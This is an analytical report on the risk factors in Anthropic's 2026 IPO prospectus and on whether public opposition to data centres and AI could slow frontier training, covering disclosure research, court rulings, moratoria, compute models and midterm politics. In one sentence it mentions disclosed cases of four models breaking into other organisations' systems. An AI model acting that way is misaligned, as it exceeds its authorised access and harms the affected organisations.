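Campbell and colleagues counted risk-related words in 9,076 annual reports. Companies with more debt and more volatile shares wrote more about risk, and indebted companies devoted more of their risk-factor section to financial risks. The researchers followed each company's shares for 250 trading days after the filing. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of disclosure was associated with a 1.9% rise in volatility and a 2.5% rise in beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the market. A beta of 1 would become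 1.025, which few investors would notice.

In a study that Campbell and colleagues discuss, Todd Kravet and Volkan Muslu measured yearly changes in the number of sentences about risk in companies' full annual reports. When companies added such sentences, their share prices were more volatile afterwards. But the link was weaker where a company's changes differed from those of its industry, which supports the criticism that much of what individual companies write is boilerplate.

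Specific warnings are more useful than long ones. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, used software to count names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money in 14,865 annual reports filed between 2006 and 2011. By their measure, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" is more specific than a sentence about an unnamed region and supplier. Share prices moved about 4% up or down relative to the market in the three days around an average filing. A one-standard-deviation increase in specificity added 0.08 percentage points to this movement.

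The effect is small, but it does not seem to arise merely from the kind of company that writes specifically. Hope and colleagues matched the same companies' later specificity scores to market reactions in 2001–2004, before annual reports had to include risk factors, and found no link. Sums of money and dates contributed most to the effect. They also checked 627 sets of forecasts by analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who estimate a best and a worst case for each share. A wide gap between the two reliably predicted a large surprise in the share price only for companies with specific risk factors.

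One of their results applies directly to AI developers. Companies that spend heavily on research and development (R&D) gave fewer specifics, presumably to keep information from competitors. The extra market reaction appeared only among companies that spend less on R&D.

Risk factors may also have become less informative over time. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang found in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (2019) that share, option and bond prices reacted to unexpected disclosures in 2006–2008, but much less in 2009–2014. The link between risk factors and a company's later risk of bankruptcy weakened too. The decline came from new warnings, not from those that companies repeated every year.

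Investors may overlook informative risk factors, so a weak market reaction doesn't prove that the text is empty. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared each company's reports with its earlier ones. Changes in wording predicted later profits, news and bankruptcies, but share prices moved only when the news arrived, not when the reports came out. Changes to the risk factors predicted returns better than changes to management's discussion of the business, according to NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*. *Lazy Prices* and the study by Beatty and colleagues are hard to reconcile completely, but both suggest that a reader cannot rely on the market to have absorbed a warning.

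All this research measures how risky a company is overall. It does not show that a company that warns of a strike is more likely to have one, and most of it covers annual reports rather than the prospectuses of companies going public. It does suggest looking at specific details and at changes. For example, within nine months Microsoft went from warning of "local moratoriums" to warning of state ones and "increasingly coordinated opposition", which is more informative than the length of any company's risk section.

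### When "could" is misleading

Two cases against technology companies show what managers must admit to avoid liability. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not tell investors. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet said that its risk factors had not materially changed, although those risk factors described privacy failures only as something that could happen. Shareholders sued after the press revealed the flaw. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed their claims over the two reports to proceed.

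The same court applied this reasoning to Facebook in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023). In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data. The shareholders alleged that it already knew the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, the Ninth Circuit relied on its own precedent, under which a warning that something "could" occur is misleading if the company doesn't add that it already has. The ruling revived the case, which a lower court had dismissed, but the shareholders still had to prove the rest of their case.

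Facebook appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, arguing that lower courts followed three different rules. It said the Sixth Circuit does not require companies to disclose past instances of a risk, while six other circuits require it only if the company knows that the event will harm the business. Facebook said the Ninth Circuit's rule was stricter than all the others. The shareholders denied that the courts disagreed. After hearing arguments, the justices dismissed the appeal without settling the question, so the Ninth Circuit's decision stands, as the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner notes. Anthropic, Alphabet and Microsoft all have their headquarters in states that the Ninth Circuit covers.

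The Facebook ruling also covered a warning about public attitudes, in which the company said people might not see its products as "useful, reliable, and trustworthy". The court rejected the shareholders' claim over that warning because they had not alleged that the public had already lost trust when Facebook filed its report.

Suppose a county adopts a moratorium on data centres in March and freezes an AI company's permits. In May the company writes that local governments "could restrict construction". Shareholders would have a good argument that this is misleading, and they could prove the date of the vote from the county's minutes. They would have a much weaker case against a warning that the public "could turn against AI", because that doesn't become true on a particular day. Companies therefore have a stronger legal reason to be exact about moratoria and lawsuits than about public opinion.

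The filings fit this pattern. Microsoft writes that it faces moratoria, and Anthropic states that data centres have prompted controversy. But Anthropic describes a "public backlash" after an accident only as a possibility. SpaceX includes a general notice that its examples do not indicate whether a risk has already occurred, which looks like an attempt to avoid the whole argument.

These cases concern events that had already happened, so liability makes a company's admission that something has happened believable. But managers lose almost nothing by adding a warning about a remote danger, so a warning about a future law doesn't show how likely they think that law is.

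### What Anthropic's warnings are worth

Anthropic's 69,800 words of risk factors make up about 30% of the filing, by Chakravorti's count. In the annual reports that Campbell and colleagues studied, the average share was 11%, though prospectuses usually contain more warnings than annual reports. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

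The length of the risk disclosures probably reflects several things, including strict liability for prospectuses, an unusual technology and very large financial commitments, so it can't be used to measure fear. By the standards of the research and the court rulings, the most informative passages are those with checkable facts, such as the dispute with the Pentagon and the four models that broke into other organisations' systems. The phrase "sweeping regulatory responses" is less informative because it specifies no date, amount, place or law.

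Anthropic also has no earlier annual reports to compare with this text. The nearest substitute is the confidential drafts it had to publish before its road show. A paragraph on backlash that its lawyers added between June and October would be more revealing than one that was there from the start. Its first annual report will allow a better comparison, especially if Anthropic changes "could" to "has" when describing a risk.

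Other AI companies may copy Anthropic's warnings. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* treats the filing as a precedent for later offerings. If OpenAI's eventual prospectus contains a similar paragraph about backlash, readers will learn little from it unless OpenAI adds its own details.

### Critics of the warnings

A risk factor doesn't commit a company to any action, so Anthropic can warn that its models may become dangerous and still train new ones. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute accuses it of roughly this. In a post that DMNews reproduces in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), he writes that AI companies' leaders warn of self-improving AI in public while boasting about it to investors as a "competitive advantage". When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace the training of its systems,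 "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". That promise is stronger than anything in the quoted risk factors, but it lets Anthropic decide when it is confident.

Other critics object that the warnings address the wrong people. Investors can weigh the danger against a profit, but people without shares face the danger with no profit in return. Chakravorti, who wants a second prospectus for the public, keeps a register of 103 AI risks based on investigations, court cases and other reports. Its examples include a Polish doctor whose skills declined after relying on an algorithm and a Kenyan moderator who labeled traumatic material. He finds that Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

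Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance shareholders' interests with the public's. Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says its reports so far describe effort rather than results. A demand for better reports would build on this existing duty, whereas securities law was never meant to protect bystanders.

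Senator Elizabeth Warren also worries about investors. In a letter to Amodei quoted by DMNews, she called for closer examination of the risks before public markets were exposed to them. Many people will own Anthropic shares through a pension fund without having read the prospectus, so it is hard to say that they accepted the risks.

The usual defence of risk factors is that candour helps investors, and some evidence supports it. After controlling for the extra risk that companies disclosed, Campbell and colleagues found a smaller gap between buying and selling prices, a sign that some traders had less of an information advantage. *The Effect of Risk Factor Disclosures on the Pricing of Credit Default Swaps* (2017) reports that insurance against a company's default became cheaper once its risk factors were available, apparently because investors prefer a known danger to a vague one.

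Candour is also more believable when it exposes a company to lawsuits. Chakravorti notes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". An injured customer could cite them as proof that the company knew of the danger. But the same text may also protect Anthropic against its own shareholders. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that compulsory risk factors may count as the cautionary language that shields a company's forecasts from shareholder lawsuits. That statutory shield did not cover the IPO, but it can cover forecasts Anthropic makes as a listed company.

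### What the share price shows

Investors bought the shares eagerly. On 18 November, Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above its expected range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026)). The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price but 13% below the opening price. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

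Reports of the amount raised vary because the banks took up an option to buy more shares, which increased the total from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion. Of the final total, $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately, at the same price, to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026).

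All this happened about two weeks after voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure, and three weeks after the prospectus became public. The price can't show whether investors dismissed the backlash.

A share price reflects both the probability of a halt and what the company would be worth with and without one. Suppose Anthropic's shares would be worth $20 after a halt, because it could still sell its existing models. If investors think the shares would be worth $90 without a halt, a price of $83 implies a 10% chance of one. If they think the shares would be worth $146, the same price implies a 50% chance. Outsiders can't tell from the price alone which of these views investors hold.

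Some buyers surely think a halt is very unlikely. Others may think they cannot protect themselves against one. A worldwide halt would also hit chipmakers, cloud companies and most funds that hold them, so avoiding Anthropic would spare an investor only part of the loss. In theory, investors demand a lower price for an asset whose risk they cannot hedge, which makes it even harder to infer the probability of a halt from the price. In practice, a fund manager whose rivals all own Anthropic may worry more about missing a gain than about a loss they would all share.

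Many buyers also expect to sell before any halt occurs. If the chance of a halt is 5% a year, someone who holds the shares for three months faces a risk of just over 1%. Someone who bought at $83 and sold at the opening the next morning made 34% and had almost no reason to think about legislation. The seven technology companies had their own reasons to buy, since several of them supply Anthropic with chips or computing and gain when it can afford to buy more.

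The first-day gain is not evidence of investors' confidence on this point either. Banks usually set the offer price below what they expect the market to pay, so that the sale succeeds.

Now that the shares trade daily, researchers can look for better evidence in how the price reacts to news. Suppose a congressional committee approved a moratorium on training and Anthropic's shares fell 6% more than the market. If investors believed the shares would lose three-quarters of their value under a moratorium, the drop would imply that the vote had raised their estimate of the chance of one by about eight percentage points.

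## Can opposition to data centres slow frontier development?

Opponents of data centres blocked or delayed US projects worth almost $200 billion in the first half of 2026, the clearest effect of the backlash on AI companies' plans. The effect on frontier development is much smaller, because a developer that loses one site can usually build on another, and better methods now account for more of the progress than additional chips do. The local bans adopted so far have probably delayed frontier development by weeks. If AI developers could add no computing power at all, the delay would be about 20 months by a rough calculation, or several years if research also slowed.

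### How a project gets approved

A developer usually looks for land near high-voltage power lines and signs an option to buy it, often before the neighbours know which company would use the data centre. The developer then needs several approvals.

| What the developer needs | Who usually decides | What opponents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and site plan | Town council, township or county board | Speak at hearings, vote members out, seek a referendum, sue |
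| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator, supervised by a state commission | Object to the cost for other customers, press the governor for a pause |
| Water supply and wastewater | Water utility and state environmental agency | Challenge the permit |
| Air permit for generators or gas turbines | Environmental agency | Submit objections, sue |
| Earthmoving and drainage | State or county agency | Challenge the permit |

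Residents have the most influence at the zoning stage. Farmland is rarely zoned for data centres, so the developer has to ask local officials to rezone it, and those officials can lose their seats over the vote. They also have wide discretion, whereas an environmental agency normally has to grant a permit if the application meets its standards. A lawsuit can still delay the project.

Neighbours don't get a vote on a data centre's grid connection, but data centres can add to their electricity bills. *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) cites the regional grid's market monitor, which attributed $29.4 billion in charges to data centres over four auctions, or 46% of the total cost. In these auctions, the grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand is high. Customers paid the charges through their bills.

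Each approval is a possible veto point, where one body can block the project. Suppose a developer needs five approvals and has a 90% chance of getting each. If the decisions are independent, it has a 59% chance of getting all five. But a company that tries three such sites has a 93% chance of getting at least one fully approved. Opponents can therefore block many individual sites without preventing the company from building a data centre.

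The order of approvals also affects how much leverage local officials have over developers. *What Shapiro's new data center order does — and doesn't* (Meyer, 2026) explains that a developer in Pennsylvania could previously get state permits and break ground before it had zoning approval. Local officials could then feel pressure to approve a site where work had already begun. Since August 2026, developers of all but the smallest data centres have had to show their local approvals before the state issues a permit.

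### Blocked, delayed or moved

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, publishes the best-known count of data centre projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed, along with their total value. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 such projects between January and March, worth about $130 billion. For April to June, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives 45 projects worth $68 billion. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026).

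The opposition also became better organised. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. But the value of disrupted projects fell by almost half in the second quarter. One quarter is too short to show a trend, because a few very large projects can change the total.

These totals combine projects that were blocked with projects that were only delayed. An earlier Data Center Watch report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, separated the two. Over about two years, opponents had blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed another $46 billion. If the blocked share was still 28% of the value in the first half of 2026, about $56 billion of the $198 billion would be blocked and the rest delayed. This is only a guess, because opponents may have become more effective since the earlier report.

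"Delayed" is a broad category too. A $10 billion project that opens three months late adds as much to the total as one that opens three years late.

None of these figures shows how many projects moved. If a county rejects a data centre and the developer builds it 80 kilometres away, the figures count the first project as blocked and don't subtract the second. The company that wanted the computers loses the extra time and money, not the value of the original project.

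Many of the projects might never have opened anyway. Developers often propose a data centre before they have a customer for it, and some propose several in the hope of building one. Pennsylvania had reports of more than 100 proposals in August, but the state had received permit applications for only 20. Meyer reports that five had the permits they needed. In Texas, companies had requested 474 gigawatts (GW) of new power, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Foley's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The data-centre share, roughly 427 GW, is about 39 times the 10.9 GW of capacity that the property firm CBRE counted in the main US data-centre markets, and most of it will not be built.

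Most press reports repeat Data Center Watch's numbers without checking them against a separate count, and the numbers can end up linked to the wrong period. For example, the law firm McGuireWoods (2026) attributes the $64 billion to more than 100 local bans and restrictions enacted in 2026, although the figure comes from the earlier report.

Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports record data centre construction in the first half of 2026, even though opponents disrupted $198 billion of projects in the same six months. Builders might have started even more without the opposition, but they were not short of sites overall, and Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the market with the most construction. Demand grew even faster, and only 1.4% of capacity in the main markets was vacant.

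Vincent reports that local approvals now constrain building, as power and fibre connections already did. This makes it hard to say how much of any delay is due to opposition. Patrizio reported in July 2026 that up to half of the data centre capacity due that year could be late (*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). Opposition can explain only part of a shortfall that large, because a project due to open in 2026 would normally have received zoning approval long before.

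### Ballots and local bans

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data-centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*) and won only in Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Voters were worried about energy bills, land use and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). Opponents of data centres had given Gallup similar reasons.

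Eight towns in Maine passed bans on data centres by wide margins, though only North Berwick made its ban permanent (O'Connor, 2026, *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*). These results are strong evidence of public opinion, but much weaker evidence about future computing capacity. If nobody has offered to build a data centre in a town, the town can ban them without giving up any jobs or tax revenue, and the industry loses only a place it might have considered later.

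Many local governments now act before they receive a proposal. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, lists several:

- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months in June while officials wrote land-use and environmental rules.
- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium on data centres after developers approached neighbouring communities.
- Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centres through 2031 because of its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed a specific project.
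- Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centres after Google proposed a $2 billion project in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota.

The vote in Superior could not stop Google's project, because Hermantown is in another state.

A pause in Loudoun County, Virginia, matters more in practice. The county has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, and the trade publication DCD reported that its board voted in September to pause new applications, though existing data centres can keep running. Developers want to build there because it already has fibre connections, substations and other data centres, which they can't easily find together in an undeveloped county.

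### What happened to the state moratoria

By 2026, legislators in 15 states had introduced bills for a moratorium on new data centres, according to a briefing paper for the North Dakota Legislature. The bills differed greatly in scope. The Rockefeller Institute, a policy research centre in New York, notes that a Virginia bill would have covered data centres of 1 megawatt (MW) or more, while a South Dakota bill would have covered only those of 50 MW or more. Wisconsin's proposal was unusual because it would have prohibited existing data centres from operating. Such a law could take computing power away from AI companies, whereas the others would only stop them from adding more.

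| State | Measure | Which data centres | How long | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Bill LD 307 | Over 20 MW | Until November 2027 | Vetoed in April, override failed |
| New York | Executive order, 14 July | 50 MW or more | Up to a year | In force |
| New York | Bill passed on 4 June | Over 20 MW | One year | On its way to the governor |
| Texas | Governor's directive, 3 August | All those seeking a grid connection | Until the state completes an audit | Environmental permit reviews resumed in November |
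| Pennsylvania | Executive order, 18 August | Over 25 MW | No end date | In force, but not a moratorium |

Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In her office's announcement, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former mill in the town of Jay. The town and its region strongly supported that project.

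Maine's House fell 20 votes short of overriding Janet Mills' veto of a statewide data centre ban. On 29 April it voted 72–65 to override (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*), but with 137 members voting, a two-thirds majority required 92 votes. The Senate voted 20–11 to sustain the veto (Kail, *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills' veto of data center ban*). Data Center Watch wrote that Maine had come "within one House vote" of a ban, which can sound closer than the result was.

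New York's legislature acted next, passing a bill in June for a one-year moratorium on permits for data centres above 20 MW (New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). The moratorium in the first version would have lasted three years. Before the bill reached her, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower executive order. Under the order, the state environmental agency will not issue discretionary permits for data centres of 50 MW or more unless the application was already complete (SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026)). Meanwhile, the state will study the environmental effects of data centres, according to ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies.

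The order immediately halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). That is about 5% of the value of the projects that local opponents disrupted nationwide in the first half of the year. Legislators also want Hochul to sign their bill, which had not yet reached her desk on 2 December (Dalban (2026), *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*). The bill would cover the projects between 20 and 50 MW that her order leaves out.

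Texas mattered more to the industry because companies want to build so much there. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, told the state's utility commission and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre seeking a connection. No project could move forward until they finished (Texas Governor's Office, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). BloombergNEF analysts warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026).

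ERCOT aimed to complete the audit by December (Walton 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). Environmental regulators had begun reviewing data-centre permits again by 18 November (Rains 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*), so that part of the pause lasted about three and a half months. An audit could even help serious developers in the long run if it removes speculative projects ahead of them in the queue.

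Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania chose to set conditions on data centres instead of banning them. A developer can sign a binding agreement to bring its own electricity supply, get a rising share of it from clean sources, limit its water use and create jobs. The state then issues permits one by one as the paperwork is ready. A developer that refuses must submit every application before it can receive any permit, and it loses the state's sales-tax exemption. Pennsylvania's sales tax is 6%, so the exemption is worth $600 million on $10 billion of equipment.

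Both kinds of developer need local approval. Aton and Marshall (2026) conclude in *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* that the order will effectively halt projects that local officials oppose. But one of Shapiro's deputies told a state board that Pennsylvania has places with "one house every square mile", where a data centre would bother nobody. The conditions also favour the richest companies, which spend tens of billions of dollars a year and can afford the power supply and community outreach plan that a speculator with an option to buy land cannot. The order may therefore leave frontier developers with fewer rivals for land and electricity.

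### From fewer buildings to later models

Losing a data centre delays frontier development only if it leaves researchers with less computing power. Even then, better methods can partly make up for the loss. A simple model multiplies the amount of computing power by how efficiently developers use it, and calls the result effective compute. If a company doubles its chips and adopts a training method that needs a third of the computation for the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold.

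*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If we assume, for illustration, that physical computing power grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. It would then take about 2.2 years to grow a thousandfold (log 1,000 / log 24).

| Growth in physical compute per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Time to a thousandfold increase | Delay |
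|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | Sixfold | 2.2 years | None |
| Twofold | Sixfold | 2.8 years | 7 months |
| None | Sixfold | 3.9 years | 20 months |
| Twofold | Fourfold | 3.3 years | 14 months |
| None | Threefold | 6.3 years | 49 months |

In the second and third rows, opposition reduces the supply of computing power but research continues as before, so even a complete freeze does not stop progress. If physical compute would otherwise have grown only twofold a year, a freeze adds 13 months instead of 20 because it prevents less growth.

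The effect of a temporary shortage is smaller still. If half of the computing power due in one year failed to arrive, developers would end the year with 2.5 times as much as they started with, instead of four times. On the model's assumptions, this would put them just under two months behind. If opponents permanently reduced total computing power by a tenth, developers would be 12 days behind. The measures in force in late 2026 are closer to the second case, since most of them apply to places where companies were not building much.

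The last two rows show the model's main weakness. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If a freeze on computing power also halved the yearly algorithmic gain from sixfold to threefold, it would delay a thousandfold increase by about four years. Nobody knows how strong this link is. Researchers short of chips might choose their experiments more carefully and lose little. But some methods only show their value at a large scale, and a laboratory without enough chips to test them at that scale may never find out that they work.

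AI systems now do part of the research, which could change the result in either direction. If they doubled the algorithmic gain to twelvefold a year, a freeze on physical compute would add only 12 months. But these systems run on the same scarce chips, so a freeze would also limit how many a company could use.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives reasons for both views in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability gains in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

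A training run of 10²⁶ operations could fit in a small data centre. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, about 32,000 chips would complete the run in 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 45 MW, which is too little for New York's order to apply and less than half a percent of the capacity in the main US markets. Newer chips would need less power for the same work.

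Opponents of new data centres cannot prevent training runs of this size, because companies already have far more computers than such runs need. They could, however, restrict companies' other uses of chips, including serving customers and running the many experiments that precede a final training run. Both of Kaplan's points can therefore be right, because the final run needs relatively few chips but the research that makes it so efficient needs a great many.

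### Ways around a ban

Developers can keep adding computing power in several ways, most obviously by building in another county, state or country where there is less opposition. Moving takes time, and foreign sites have their own political and security problems. But data centres used to train models don't need to be near users, so developers can build them in remote places that would suit a consumer service less well.

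Companies can also use sites that already have electricity. In August, Wallstreetcn reported that Anthropic had signed a $9.1 billion long-term computing contract with Riot, a bitcoin-mining company. Bitcoin miners already have large grid connections, so they don't have to wait for new ones. Owners of existing data centres can replace old chips with ones that do more work per watt. Computing power can therefore grow for a while without any new buildings, so a moratorium on construction would not produce the complete freeze in the table.

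Some companies generate their own electricity. By August, seven of the largest AI companies had pledged to build, bring or buy new power for their data centres and to pay for the grid upgrades they need, though the pledge is not binding. Keeping it would answer the complaint about household bills. But a developer that builds a private gas plant avoids one veto point and may face another, because the plant needs an air permit and its neighbours can sue over the pollution, as SpaceX found in Southaven.

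The last option is to move chips from customers to researchers. Suppose a company plans to have 1,000 MW, with 300 for research and 700 for customers, but an expansion falls through and leaves it 200 MW short. If researchers bear the whole loss, they get only a third of the capacity they expected. If customers bear it, the company can serve 29% less demand and loses revenue that would have paid for future chips. It can't easily rent replacements, because little capacity is vacant. Lost revenue can therefore slow research later, even if the shortage spares it at first.

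Timing also limits what local opponents can achieve. A large data centre often takes two years or more to plan and build, so a zoning vote in November 2026 mostly affects computers that would be switched on in 2028 or later. On the model's assumptions, effective compute will have grown several hundredfold by then. Opponents who want to stop a particular generation of models would have to target existing data centres, which almost none of the current measures do.

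A long series of local defeats could still slow frontier development. Developers who leave one place concentrate in others, where they compete for the same electricity and give more people a reason to object. Northern Virginia and Texas, two of the places where the industry most wants to build, both imposed some kind of pause within seven weeks of each other. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists the Texas governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, among the Democrats who campaigned on the issue. She had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature, which meets in January, could pass restrictions. If several large states adopted lasting limits at once, moving would become much harder, and the delay could grow from weeks to many months. Only a federal moratorium, which some members of Congress have proposed, would close the whole country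 to new data centres.

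## Could public pressure produce a law that stops frontier training?

Congress is very unlikely to ban frontier training before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The November 2026 elections put many opponents of data centres in office, but they campaigned mainly on electricity bills and water, and Trump can veto what they pass. A serious accident could change the politics within weeks. The executive branch can also act without Congress, as it did in June when a government order led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. Even a complete American halt would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so stopping the whole field would take an agreement that several governments could verify.

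### What majority opinion is worth

Political scientists disagree about how closely American governments follow majority opinion. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government then made each change. Once they allowed for the views of affluent people and organised interest groups, the views of the average citizen had almost no measurable effect. They also found a strong bias towards leaving things as they are. When 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

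Critics accept the data but dispute the conclusion. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien point out that the middle class and the rich agreed on about nine-tenths of those questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, compared public opinion and state law on 39 policies. The law matched the majority's view only about half the time, though it did so more often on issues that got more attention.

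These results suggest caution about polls in which three-quarters of Americans want more AI regulation. A ban on training would be a very large change, and few voters rank AI among their main concerns. But campaigners do not face united opposition from the rich and powerful. Some technology investors are paying to prevent regulation, while the heads of several AI companies say development should slow down.

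Protest can move both voters and legislators. On 15 April 2009, supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States, but rain kept people at home in some places. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) used the rain to estimate the protests' effect, treating it as almost random because it has nothing to do with local politics. Where the day stayed dry, the movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and local members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each extra protester produced well over one extra Republican vote.

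Violence can have the opposite effect. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the 1960s and early 1970s. White voters who lived near nonviolent protests became more likely to vote Democratic. Wasow estimates that violent protests moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, probably enough to decide the presidential election. If the same holds for AI, the attack on Sam Altman's home did not help campaigners.

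The groups fighting data centres resemble the Tea Party more than PauseAI does, because they have hundreds of local chapters across many congressional districts, where representatives will notice them. A hunger strike by a few people in San Francisco puts pressure on one or two representatives at most.

### What the midterms showed

In the 2026 midterms, Democrats took both chambers of Congress, and at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). Campaigns spent over $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one (ABC News, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, 2026).

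Pollsters disagree on how much the issue mattered. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that AI ranked last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1%. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue. The most likely explanation is that the pollsters asked different questions. A voter who has to choose one reason will usually choose prices, but can still call data centres important when asked about them separately.

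When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, his respondents also chose AI companies and data centres, alongside health insurers and drug companies. They would apparently welcome action against AI even though they hadn't voted for it.

The parties' reputations on AI are still forming. In a September poll Republicans had a small lead on handling the technology. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas in a later exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power. Climate Power has an obvious interest in that result, but both polls could be right, since a voter may trust one party on technology and the other on electricity bills.

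Legislators who had pushed hardest to speed up data-centre construction were the most likely to lose their seats, according to a Newsweek analysis cited in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). This does not prove that they lost because of data centres. If most of them were Republicans, they would have lost more often than other incumbents anyway, because 2026 was a very bad year for their party.

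The candidates' behaviour is better evidence. David Crowley, the Democrat who won the governorship of Wisconsin, first opposed any moratorium on data centres. His Republican opponent attacked him for it, and he changed his mind. When both parties compete to sound tougher, they must think the issue can win votes. Data Center Watch found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor favour stricter rules or limits on data centres, and 12 support bans or moratoria.

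ABC News reports no comparable pledges about training. The closest evidence of public support for a halt is an October survey in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). But opposing something in a survey takes no effort, and candidates had little reason to think these people would base their votes on it.

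### The industry's money

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that super PACs funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Super PACs are political committees that may raise unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The money came from two opposing networks.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. These would fall far short of a halt, so neither network was funding a push for the campaigners' main demand.

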